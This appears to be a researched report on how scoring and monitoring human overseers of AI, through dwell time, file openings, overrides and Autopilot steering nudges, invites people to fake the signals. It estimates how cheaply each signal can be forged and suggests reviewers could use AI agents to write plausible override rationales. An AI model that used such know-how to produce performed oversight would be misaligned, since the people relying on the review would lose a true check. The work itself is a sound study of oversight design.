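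A stronger incentive may also make the reviewer work harder overall. The condition still holds in that case, as long as a minute spent on signals is as tiring as a minute spent judging. All of the extra effort then goes into signals, along with some of the time that used to go into judging, so a manager would see a busier reviewer with a better score.

The result is different when the two activities don't compete. If the reviewer can produce the signal in spare moments that couldn't have been used for judging, a stronger incentive can increase both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider activities that make each other easier. In their teaching example, rewarding basic skills becomes more attractive if teaching them makes higher-order thinking easier to teach. Opening evidence could work like this, since opening a file is the first step toward reading it. An employer who rewards file openings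 is relying on most reviewers to go on and read the file.

In a starker result of theirs, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. The best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't care how it is divided between speed and detail, so any reward for speed shifts all the effort to speed. Applied to oversight, the argument would favor no score at all where judgment is essential and nobody can measure it. But the effort shifts completely only because the contractor is indifferent. A reviewer who cares about the decisions, as ours does, shifts effort toward the scored task more gradually.

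The model also suggests that employers can encourage a task not only by rewarding it but also by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it, an option they can easily overlook. If a throughput target is discouraging careful review, an employer could relax that target instead of adding another one for dwell time. Reviewers would finish fewer cases, but they would have less reason to rush and no new number to manipulate.

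### When a good correlation misleads

In the coding-agent experiment, longer dwell times went with resolved defects, but a correlation of this kind isn't enough to justify rewarding dwell time. The economist George Baker showed why in 1992. In his model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, an imperfect measure leads workers to put their effort into the wrong situations. Even if a measure follows output closely on average, the employer still needs to know whether extra effort raises it most in the cases where that effort does the most good.

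In a hypothetical office, each reviewer gets 40 routine claims and 10 complicated ones, and nearly all the AI's errors are in the complicated ones. Before any scoring, a careful reviewer spends one minute on each routine claim and eight on each complicated one, an average of 2.4 minutes per claim. A hasty colleague spends one minute on every claim and catches far fewer errors. The office notices that reviewers who take longer catch more errors, so it sets a target average of 2.4 minutes per claim.

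The hasty reviewer can match the careful reviewer's average by spending two minutes and 45 seconds on each routine claim and still only one minute on each complicated claim. This finds few additional errors, because an extra minute raises the average equally on either kind of claim but is much more useful on a complicated one. Warnings about idle tabs or software that checked whether the reviewer was at the desk would not help, because the hasty reviewer really did spend longer reading the routine claims.

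### What each signal costs to forge

Suppose a real review takes three minutes of attention and so produces three minutes of dwell time. A reviewer can produce the same three minutes with about five seconds of attention by opening the case in a tab and turning to something else. A minute of attention therefore produces one minute of dwell time when spent judging and 36 when spent opening idle tabs. Putting *a* = 1 and *b* = 36 into the condition above gives *m* = 35*w*. The reviewer will judge only until another minute of judging is worth, for its own sake, 35 times what one recorded minute adds to their rating.

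If the software opens one case at a time, three minutes still have to pass for each case, though the reviewer can spend them on email. If several tabs can be open at once, those minutes can overlap. The hiring manager who had ten hours for 400 applications could then record three minutes for every one of them, but an auditor who added up the times would notice that they came to 20 hours.

Other signals take different amounts of time to produce. The times in this table are assumed for illustration, and the last row also assumes that 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong.

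| Signal | Cheapest forgery | Attention it takes | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes of dwell time | Leave the case open | 5 seconds | Recorded hours that exceed the shift |
| Evidence-opening | Click on the file and close it | 2 seconds | Very brief file views |
| Override | Change an output at random | 10 seconds, or about 30 with a stock reason | False overrides, if someone knows the right answers |
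| Correct catch | Override at random until one hits an error | About 200 seconds on average | Around 19 false overrides for every catch |

Correct catches are easy to produce without judgment if they are scored on their own, even though they look like the hardest signal to fake. At a 5% error rate, a conscientious reviewer who catches 80% of errors has to read 25 cases for each catch, which takes 75 minutes. Someone overriding at random needs a little over three minutes. A reviewer who overrode every output would have a perfect catch rate.

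What makes a catch expensive to forge is a penalty for false overrides. Suppose the office awards *v* points for each catch and deducts *p* points for each false override. A random override then earns, on average,

0.05*v* − 0.95*p*

This is negative once *p* is more than one nineteenth of *v*. A deduction of a tenth of the reward would therefore make guessing a losing strategy. It would barely hurt a good reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs. Over 1,000 outputs, that reviewer would gain 40*v* from catches and lose about *v* in penalties. The scheme works only if someone knows the right answers and the reviewer can't tell which cases the office will check.

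### When a scoring rule can draw out real work

An employer could also combine several signals, on the theory that faking all of them is harder than faking one. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when this can succeed, using the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, which improves both marks, or they can cheat on the test and copy the homework from the internet.

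Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds three points to the test mark alone and an hour of copying adds three to the homework mark alone. Cheating and copying are each the faster way to raise a single mark. But a student who wants to raise both marks by two points would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is 20 minutes longer than studying, because studying raises both marks at once.

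The teacher still has to choose the right weights. If the test makes up a share *q* of the final grade, and marks rise in proportion to effort, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, an hour of cheating adds 3*q* and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − *q*). Studying adds at least as much as either when *q* is between one third and two thirds. If the test counts for 90%, an hour of cheating adds 2.7 points, and a student who cares only about the grade will cheat.

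The general condition follows the same logic. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some mix of other activities would produce signals at least as good as the work the evaluator wants, with less effort, no scoring rule that rewards better signals can induce that work. If no such mix exists, a simple weighted sum of the signals can induce it, given suitable weights.

Most review dashboards would fail this test badly. On the assumptions above, a reviewer needs five seconds of attention to leave the tab open, two to click on the file and another 20 to paste in a stock reason. That is 27 seconds, compared with 180 for a real review, so reweighting those three signals won't help. Adding more metrics might not make faking take much longer, since a single action can count toward several of them. A file left open on the screen, for example, counts toward both evidence-opening and dwell time. The office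 would need to score something that a real review produces anyway and that takes at least another 153 seconds to fake. A correct verdict on a case with a known answer might work, provided that guessing is penalized.

This result assumes people who care only about the score and know exactly what raises it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops the second assumption. It models people who may not fully understand the scoring rule and who want a reasonably high chance of passing, not the highest possible score. Many reviewers are probably in that position. Their ignorance may not last, though. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that information about a secret rule tends to leak through the decisions it produces, and that secrecy gives insiders an advantage.

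### Law schools and their rankings

In all these models, the worker knows the difference between doing the job and producing the signal. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's 2007 study of American law schools suggests that a measure can blur that difference. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranked the schools each year by a formula that included students' admission test scores, graduates' employment and each school's reputation. Administrators broke the formula into its components and worked on those they could most easily change.

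Some schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programs, where the ranking did not count their scores, or gave their own graduates temporary jobs to improve the employment figures. Careers staff spent time tracking down former students to document their jobs when they could have been helping current students find work. Each year's ranking also partly shaped the next, because people who filled in the reputation survey often knew little about most schools and could fall back on last year's rank.

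Some of this fits the economic account, since part-time programs and temporary jobs are ways to gain points. But Espeland and Sauder found that the rankings also changed how schools defined their work and how people inside them thought about quality. The same could happen to an oversight team. It might route difficult cases into a category that the dashboard leaves out, and a supervisor who learned the job from the dashboard might sincerely believe that a good reviewer is one with good numbers. In the notation above, the measure can change what the reviewer values, and so change *m*.

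Reviewers may well face less pressure than law schools do. Law schools compete publicly for places on a single list, so one can rise only if another falls, whereas every reviewer in an office can meet a dwell-time target. The study also relied heavily on interviews, which are better for discovering how people respond to a measure than for estimating how many respond that way.

### Procedures that nobody looks at closely

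An older theory explains why some employers don't fix a badly designed metric. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in the 1970s that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they improve the work. When the official procedure gets in the way, the organization keeps it but lets daily work go on separately, which is known as decoupling. Managers then avoid close inspection because it might expose the gap between procedure and practice, and outside bodies often accept the formal arrangements at face value.

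Decoupling is most likely where outsiders can't easily judge the output. Manufacturers have to make products that work, but a school can satisfy many people by having the right courses and qualified teachers. AI-assisted hiring is more like the school. The theory therefore suggests why a company might log every click by its hiring managers but never try to measure their catch rate. This could happen even if no individual gains from a forged signal, as long as everyone finds it awkward to check.

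The theory allows for the hidden work to be good. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who keep up an official appearance may also work hard, informally, to make things turn out well. Two colleagues might discuss a doubtful claim carefully and reach a good decision, then click through the required screens in seconds, leaving a log that is an empty formality.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, applied similar ideas to inspection itself in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999). He argued that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits can do unintended harm by imposing the values of auditing on the organizations being audited. An audit is partly a ritual when going through the procedure reassures people, whatever it reveals about the work.

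*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) acknowledges that critics wanted to know how these effects sustain themselves. Power's answer is a theory of the audit trail, set out in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019). According to this theory, people who repeatedly produce records for auditors become disposed to keep producing them and to extend them to new areas. They come to treat the resulting account as plain facts about performance, even when they know how much it leaves out. This is a theoretical argument, not a measurement of how often it happens, but it fits the hiring manager whose review has lapsed into habit. The economic model doesn't account for that manager, because in it reviewers stop making empty signals as soon as the signals no longer benefit them.

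Power also gives a reason to keep records, which is that they can make a value visible and give it practical force it would otherwise lack. For example, a new reviewer may first learn that disagreeing with the machine is part of the job from a form with a space for the reason behind each override.

### Reasons to expect less gaming

Many reviewers want to get the answer right. Holmstrom and Milgrom reject the usual assumption that all work is unpleasant and suppose teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay. A radiologist who worries about missing a tumor has a large *m*, so a small bonus for dwell time is unlikely to change how they read a scan.

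Scoring may weaken that motivation. Power cites behavioral research suggesting that excessive control can crowd out good motives and make people act more selfishly. If scoring lowers *m* by more than the reward *wa* adds, the reviewer will judge less even when the signal can't be faked. Professional pride is therefore a good reason to doubt that cheating will be widespread, but a weaker reason to introduce a score.

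The simple model also exaggerates the damage when the score has a ceiling. Suppose the dashboard requires three minutes per case and gives no credit for more. The hiring manager, who has 90 seconds of attention for each application, can fake the dwell time with five of those seconds and spend the other 85 reading. Dwell time is now useless as evidence, but the manager's judgment has hardly suffered. A signal that takes more attention to produce could do more harm. If the manager has to write a rationale for every rejection, and each takes a minute, only 30 seconds remain for reading the application.

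Reviewers can also learn from their scores. In the coding-agent experiment, feedback on earlier solutions may have helped participants fix more silent defects in later tasks. In the model, feedback that makes each minute of judging more productive raises *a* for any score that counts correct decisions. Feedback about dwell time has no such effect, because finding out that they averaged 100 seconds against a target of 120 doesn't teach a reviewer anything about claims.

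Some signals are also much easier to produce for people who have done the work. A question about a detail in the file takes a moment to answer for someone who has just read it and longer for someone who hasn't. A 30-second lock on the approval button, by contrast, delays careful and careless reviewers equally, so waiting it out doesn't show which kind a reviewer is. Questions about details would probably get more people to open the file and look through it, but they would be less useful for showing that anyone had weighed its contents, because a reviewer can search for one fact and ignore the rest.

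### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories disagree at several points where an employer or a researcher could check them:

- If scoring improves judgment, the scored signal and the catch rate should rise together, without a matching rise in false overrides. If it produces performed engagement, the signal should rise much more than the catch rate, and the correlation between them should weaken.
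- Dwell time and evidence-opening should inflate sooner than signals that take more effort to forge.
- A reward for overrides alone should increase false overrides more than catches, especially where errors are rare.
- Unscored work should suffer most when reviewers have no spare time and the signal takes real attention to produce. Reviewers with slack may manage both.
- If control crowds out motivation, catch rates should fall in some workplaces even where nobody can fake the signal.
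- Organizations that can't easily tell good decisions from bad ones should collect plenty of behavioral metrics and make little effort to measure catch rates.
- When an employer withdraws a score, reviewers who were responding to the reward should stop making empty signals fairly soon. If Power is right about habit, many will carry on.

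## What does monitoring do to work, on average and over time?

Few employers have scored people who review AI, but researchers have studied electronic monitoring in other jobs since the 1980s. Electronic monitoring means using technology to observe, record and analyze what workers do. Most of the people in these studies handled calls, did clerical work or performed simple tasks in a laboratory, so they needed less judgment than an AI reviewer does. Findings about how they reacted to being monitored are more likely to apply to AI reviewers than findings about the work itself.

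### Two large reviews of the evidence

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 233 correlations between monitoring and work outcomes from 70 samples. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress, slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more counterproductive behavior, such as loafing or wasting the employer's resources. It had no overall relationship with performance.

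*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), the early draft of a second analysis, pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. It found a small gain in performance on people's main tasks, with a correlation of 0.11, but no clear gain when all kinds of performance were combined. The final version, published online in 2022 with 94 samples, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. It also found that monitoring was associated with more stress, whatever form the monitoring took.

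| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, all kinds | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Counterproductive behavior | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | No estimate |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. All these effects are small. With a correlation of 0.11 and half of workers monitored, about 54% of monitored workers would report more stress than the overall median, compared with about 46% of unmonitored workers.

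Both teams studied when monitoring improves work, and their findings conflict. In the draft by Ravid and colleagues, task performance rose most where employers monitored for safety or record-keeping (0.20), rose a little where they monitored to appraise workers (0.08), and did not rise where they gave no purpose (−0.05). Siegel and colleagues found −0.04 where monitoring was meant to maintain performance and 0.03 where workers heard no reason, but a difference that small could easily be chance. An employer therefore can't count on monitoring to improve work just because it announces a purpose.

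Other features seem to matter more for how workers feel. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback on their performance, and −0.02 where it gave none. Job satisfaction was lower with feedback, and lower when employers combined monitoring with performance targets. These figures are tentative, since each comes from only two to four samples. A dashboard that showed reviewers their dwell time against a target would involve both feedback and targets. Neither clearly improved performance.

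The draft by Ravid and colleagues also found that workers had better attitudes where employers were more open about the monitoring. But only two studies had tested how openness affects task performance, too few for the team to pool. This gap is unfortunate for AI oversight, because the main difference between reviewers who are scored and reviewers who are only logged is that the scored reviewers know what the log is used for.

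Newer work has found much the same. In *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) reviewed several lines of research and concluded that the overall effect on performance appears neutral. In *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, Siegel, König and Jörg (2025) surveyed industrial workers at 29 German organizations and again found more stress among those who reported more monitoring. None of the three factors they had expected to weaken this link made a detectable difference: whether workers saw the monitoring as supportive, had a supervisor who consulted them, or had an influential works council.

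The finding on stress probably carries over to AI reviewers, since it appears across very different kinds of monitoring. The finding on performance is weaker evidence about them, because hardly anyone in these studies had to decide whether a plausible answer was wrong. Many of the experiments used students and lasted minutes. In one that Siegel and colleagues mention, undergraduates spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box. Laboratory studies also rarely tie pay or careers to the results. In field studies, most of which took place in call centers, the correlation with performance was slightly higher, at 0.04, but still not clearly above zero.

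### What an average of zero leaves out

Monitoring can affect performance in some settings even if its average effect is zero. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, which would put it between −0.11 and 0.09 in roughly two thirds of settings. They also cite Stanton and Julian (2002), who found that employees concentrated on the work their employer monitored and neglected the rest. Losses on unmonitored tasks can therefore offset gains on monitored ones.

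A more serious problem for this question is that the average effect on output does not show whether a signal is truthful. Suppose half the reviewers in an office are careful and half are hasty, and the office starts to score dwell time, meaning how long each case stays open. The hasty reviewers then leave each case open longer without reading any more of it.

| Reviewers | Dwell time before scoring | Dwell time after | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
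|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful half | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| Hasty half | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 40% | 40% |
| Whole office | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 60% | 60% |

A researcher who measured performance by catch rate would conclude that scoring had no effect, while one who used dwell time would report a 50% gain. Neither would notice that the office can no longer tell the two groups apart, as it once could from dwell time alone. This can happen even when performance really improves. If the hasty half also read a little more and caught 50% of errors, average performance would rise, but dwell time would still not identify them.

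To find out whether a signal still reflects the behavior behind it, researchers need to record the two separately. Studies of hand hygiene in hospitals come close to this, because an inspector and an electronic sensor can both count how often staff clean their hands. Siegel and colleagues excluded these studies from their analysis, reasoning that cleaning one's hands is a single, well-defined act, unlike most work. Opening an evidence file is also a single, well-defined act, so the excluded studies may be a better guide to behavioral metrics than many of the included ones.

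### The Hawthorne effect and its uncertain origins

Health researchers usually call a change in behavior under observation the Hawthorne effect. The name comes from a Western Electric factory near Chicago where, in the 1920s, investigators varied the lighting to see how it affected output. According to the textbook story, output rose whether they raised or lowered the lighting, because the workers were responding to the attention.

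The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the original lighting data and reported in 2011 that the data did not show the famous pattern, only weaker hints that the workers had responded to the experiment. Jim McCambridge, John Witton and Diana Elbourne reviewed 19 later studies, most of them in health research, and concluded in 2014 that taking part in a study can change what people do, but that little was known about how much, when or why. The label "Hawthorne effect" is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a reviewer will respond to a score. The hand hygiene studies are more useful because they measured how large the change was, where it occurred and how long it lasted.

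### Clean hands within sight of an inspector

Many hospitals send auditors onto the wards to observe and record how often staff clean their hands when they should. For *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used an electronic system to record every use of soap or hand rub in two units of a Canadian hospital for eight months. The system also tracked where the auditors were.

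Infection Control Today's *Healthcare Worker Hand Hygiene Rates Increase Three-fold When Auditors are Visible* reports that hand hygiene dispensers an auditor could see were used 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time and 1.07 for the visible dispensers during the previous week. Use was 1.50 an hour in the few minutes before the auditors arrived, so the increase coincided with their arrival. Use did not change significantly inside patients' rooms. The comparison involved only 12 audits, but it shows that people can limit their response to monitoring to the place where someone is counting.

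*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that sensors in a São Paulo intensive care unit recorded compliance of 70.6% when human auditors were present and 40.3% when they were not. The auditors recorded 64.7%, less than the sensors did over the same periods, so stricter counting by the sensors cannot explain the drop. Part of it may reflect the time of day, because the sensors ran around the clock and the auditors did not.

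The effect also fades quickly. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found about two and a half times as many hand-cleaning events in the room nearest the auditor on two transplant wards in Toronto. The increase lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left.

*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) found no lasting effect of observation in a German intensive care unit. A trained student watched the staff openly on ten mornings and recorded hand-cleaning compliance of 70%. The researchers used dispenser data to estimate that compliance was about 53% on unobserved mornings. They also reported 3.9 hand-cleaning events per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 without. That one-third drop would reduce 70% to about 47%, so compliance may have been even lower than they estimated.

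The recorded figure also depended on who was watching. It was between 80% and 85% when a well-known hygiene specialist had observed staff in the same unit over the years. Rahe and colleagues note that the staff needed no further training, because they evidently knew what to do and did it whenever someone was watching. The amount of disinfectant people used each time did not change noticeably. The researchers suggest that using that amount takes no extra time and has become automatic.

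Some hospitals show a smaller effect. Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, found nine studies that compared routine open audits with another method used at the same time. The estimates in the published version ranged from −6.9%, where the open audit gave the lower figure, to 65.3%. Many of the studies covered only a few wards and were poorly reported. The direction of the effect is still fairly well established on general wards, but no hospital could use these studies to correct its own figures.

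The gap in hand hygiene compliance between open and covert observation may have widened once the measure became more formal. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that studies found a gap of 7 to 16 percentage points before 2009, and of 30 to 34 points after the World Health Organization's "Five Moments for Hand Hygiene" became the standard that year. Each range comes from only a handful of studies in different hospitals, so this evidence is weak, but a wider gap is what we would expect if staff learn exactly which moments an auditor counts.

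Brief inspections can overstate average compliance when people comply more while being watched. If an auditor watches a ward for one hour a week, and compliance is 70% during that hour and 53% during the other 167, the hospital reports 70% although the true weekly average is 53.1%. An organization that audited a small sample of AI reviews on announced days would face the same problem.

Unlike the monitoring in these studies, most review software logs every case. Reviewers have no unobserved hour to return to, so we can learn little about a permanent log from the quick relapse seen here. The link between the signal and the work is also much closer in hand hygiene. Someone who uses the dispenser because an auditor is watching still disinfects their hands, whereas someone who opens a file for the same reason may learn nothing from it. Even in hand hygiene the link is imperfect, because a nurse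 can trigger the sensor and barely rub. Purssell and colleagues note that electronic systems cannot judge technique, and that none of the nine studies assessed it.

### Three and a half years of electronic badges

A closer parallel to a permanent log comes from hospitals where electronic badges recorded whether each caregiver used a hand-hygiene dispenser. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015; full study published in *Management Science*, 2017) followed 71 units in 42 hospitals for over three and a half years, covering more than 20 million opportunities to clean hands. Because the units started using the badges at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of the badges from general trends, such as a public campaign.

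UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that hand cleaning rose substantially when monitoring began and kept rising until month 20. It then declined slowly, and after three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring. The researchers calculated that, at that rate of decline, it would take about ten years to fall to the level before monitoring. This is a much better result than the auditors achieved, and it contradicts any simple claim that monitored behavior soon returns to normal.

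The gains were larger in units that already had strong norms about clean hands. This fits the view that monitoring helps most where people already care about the task, although such units may also have had better managers. Monitoring did not overcome fatigue. In a related study of more than 4,000 caregivers, which UCLA Anderson Review also describes, compliance fell from 43% at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35% at the end.

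Nine units later stopped monitoring individuals, and hand cleaning there fell below where it had been before the badges arrived, which Staats and colleagues had not expected. The drop suggests that monitoring had weakened staff's own reasons for cleaning their hands, in line with the research on crowding out that Power cites. A habit should have preserved some of the gain, and a response to an incentive alone should have ended with hand cleaning back at its earlier level.

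The evidence for that explanation is only suggestive. The hospitals presumably had reasons for ending monitoring in those nine units, and something else may have been going wrong there. Staff may also have taken this as a sign that management no longer cared about hand hygiene. Still, if an employer scores its overseers of AI for a trial year and then stops, they may not go back to reviewing as they did before.

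### Workers who hid their better methods

People can also respond to being watched by hiding good work. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes this at a mobile phone factory in southern China, where the floor was open so that managers could see every production line. Bernstein placed student researchers on the lines as ordinary workers, who learned that their coworkers had found many small improvements to the official procedure. When a manager came near, the workers switched back to the official procedure, partly because explaining a better method took time and could get them into trouble.

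Bernstein then had the factory hang curtains around a few lines. Output on those lines rose by as much as 10% to 15% and stayed higher over the following months. The curtains may have helped in other ways, for instance by making each line feel more like a team. The factory still counted finished phones and defects, so the workers had gained privacy only over how they worked.

People who review an AI's work may have methods like these. An experienced claims reviewer might know that most of the AI's errors show up in one field, check that field first, and open the full file only if something looks odd. If the office scores file openings, the reviewer will probably open every file, and the procedure will look uniform and thorough in the log. The reviewer would then have less time for difficult claims, and the office would never learn that most errors show up in that field. The comparison with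 a factory is limited, because a factory can test a phone as it leaves the line, but an office that can't check its decisions can't catch the errors caused by a reviewer's bad shortcut.

Monitoring may also make some people more likely to break rules. Chase Thiel, Julena Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees for *Stripped of Agency* (2021). Those who were monitored at work reported more rule-breaking, such as taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions or deliberately working slowly. The survey alone could not show that monitoring was the cause, since employers may monitor workplaces where people already misbehave. So the researchers ran an experiment in which about 200 people had a chance to cheat. The half who were told they would be electronically monitored cheated more than the others.

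Their explanation is that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct, as if keeping them honest were now the watcher's job. Participants who felt they had been treated fairly showed less of this effect. The effect is probably modest overall, given the correlation of 0.09 that Siegel and colleagues found between monitoring and counterproductive behavior. An office that scores its reviewers would still need to consider it, because human oversight depends on the reviewer feeling responsible for the decision. If scoring weakens that feeling, it makes reviewers more willing to fake reviews, in addition to giving them a score they can fake.

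### Teachers with cameras and nurses with time stamps

Two experiments in the Indian state of Rajasthan show that a monitored signal can stay accurate, but that accuracy alone doesn't make a scheme succeed. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan reported the first in *Incentives Work* (2012). Seva Mandir, a nonprofit, ran one-teacher village schools, where many teachers were often absent. In about half of 113 schools, it gave the teacher a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. A student photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted only if the photographs were at least five hours apart and showed enough children.

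In the camera schools, teachers' pay depended on the photographs. They earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten valid days and 50 rupees for each further day, while teachers in the other schools received a fixed salary. On unannounced visits, which gave the researchers an independent check, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the others. Teachers who came in were just as likely to be teaching as before, and their students' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

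This result seems to have come mainly from the money, not from the camera by itself. A teacher who had missed many days could reach the end of the month with no chance of working more than ten days, so coming in would earn nothing extra. Such teachers attended less at the end of the month than at the start of the next one, when each day counted again, although the camera recorded them in both periods.

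Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster tested a similar idea with government nurses in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008). On certain days, nurses at rural health centers had to stamp a register several times with a machine that recorded the date and time. Seva Mandir collected the records, and the district health administration was supposed to cut the pay of nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days. At first, attendance on those days was about twice as high as in comparison centers. Then the administration let nurses claim more and more exempt days, on which absences did not count. Eighteen months after it started, the scheme had no effect.

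Both programs recorded attendance in a way that was hard to forge, with a photograph of the teacher in class or a stamp made at the nurse's center, so the technology does not explain the difference. The programs differed in how they enforced attendance. Seva Mandir wanted the schools open and paid its teachers by a fixed formula. The nurses' penalties depended on local officials, who had to deal with the nurses' complaints and gained little from enforcing the rule. These officials could excuse an absence and remove the day from the count, so the nurses did not need to fake a stamp.

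An organization that scores AI oversight could do the same without anyone falsifying a log, for instance by excusing a team during a busy period and never ending the exemption. To know whether the score still meant anything, an outsider would have to look at the share of excluded cases too.

The teachers' success is harder to transfer to oversight. Teachers had to be in the classroom to teach, and once in front of a class in a village school, they had little else to do. Attendance and teaching therefore went together, which is why paying for attendance also raised test scores. A reviewer has to open a case to judge it, but can read email while the case is open, and a photograph wouldn't show whether the reviewer was thinking about the case.

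### Simulated typing and inflated AI use

Computer activity is much easier to forge than a photograph of a class. Cheap devices and programs that move a mouse or press keys have been on sale for years, and many people bought them after the move to remote work in 2020. In 2024 the bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees from its wealth and investment management business over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. Bloomberg found the cases in the bank's disclosures to a financial industry regulator.

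The case shows that some employees will fake signs of activity, even in a regulated business where getting caught can end a career. We can't infer how common this is, because the disclosures cover only people the bank caught. We also can't tell from them whether those people were neglecting their work or had finished it and wanted the afternoon off. The difference would have mattered a lot to the bank's customers, but both looked the same in the activity log.

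Reports from technology companies in 2026 describe a newer version of the same behavior. Some companies had begun to rank employees by how much they used AI tools, often by counting tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The *Financial Times* reported that some Amazon employees were giving an AI agent unnecessary tasks to raise their usage figures. The counts were accurate, since the model did process the text, but they no longer measured how useful the tools were. Unlike an idle browser tab, this kind of inflation also costs the employer money for computing.

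These reports rely on employees' accounts and can't establish how much of the recorded use was unnecessary. The pressure was also unusual because these employees, like the law schools, were competing in a ranking. But people who review AI could use agents in the same way. An agent that can carry out pointless tasks can also open files, scroll through them at a plausible speed and write a different, sensible-sounding reason for each override. With such an agent, reviewers may need no more attention to produce a written rationale than to keep a tab open, and software that searches for copied or stock explanations would find none.

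## When attention itself is checked, do people learn to satisfy the check?

Some jobs consist mostly of watching for something that rarely happens. A driver using partial automation has to notice when the car is about to make a mistake. A deputy walking past jail cells at night has to notice whether anyone inside is hurt or has stopped breathing. Because these events are rare, an uneventful shift doesn't show that anyone was watching. Carmakers and jail managers therefore measure signs of attention, such as movement of the steering wheel or the scan of a barcode on a wall. These jobs resemble scored AI review more closely than hand washing does, because people can produce the signs without doing any of the watching.

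### A steering wheel that needs a nudge

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary, and so is an overseer of an AI system. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The researchers worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They fitted the cars with cameras to compare what Autopilot registered with what the drivers were doing.

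Autopilot inferred that a driver's hands were on the wheel from a sensor that measured turning force, so a hand resting still did not register. The cars also had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring. When the sensor had registered nothing for a while, the central display showed a small gray icon, a flashing blue light and a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car began to sound tones. As a last resort, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

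Drivers ended 66% of the reminders by moving the wheel and 14% by turning a dial on it. In 126 cases, or 3%, they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of a hand. The researchers could not tell how drivers ended another 19%.

The sensor made errors in both directions. In about half of the cases the researchers could judge, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel before the reminder appeared, as Tesla's rules required. Yet a driver reading a message could satisfy the system by turning a dial. The reminders also drew attention away from the road. In the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time. This fell to 56% while the reminder was on, mainly because they were looking at the display, and recovered to 74% afterward.

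### Shorter lapses, and more of them

The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, 98% of which stopped at the first stage. Their behavior changed over the month.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

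The rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26%, and the rate of escalated ones fell by 64%. Video of the first-stage reminders, including the ten seconds before and after each one, suggests that the drivers became less attentive, though a manager who saw only the escalations would conclude that they had become much more attentive. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of that time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from the road and the share spent on activities such as eating or using a phone each rose by nine points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner once a reminder had ended.

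Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the serious warnings began. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if a system trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

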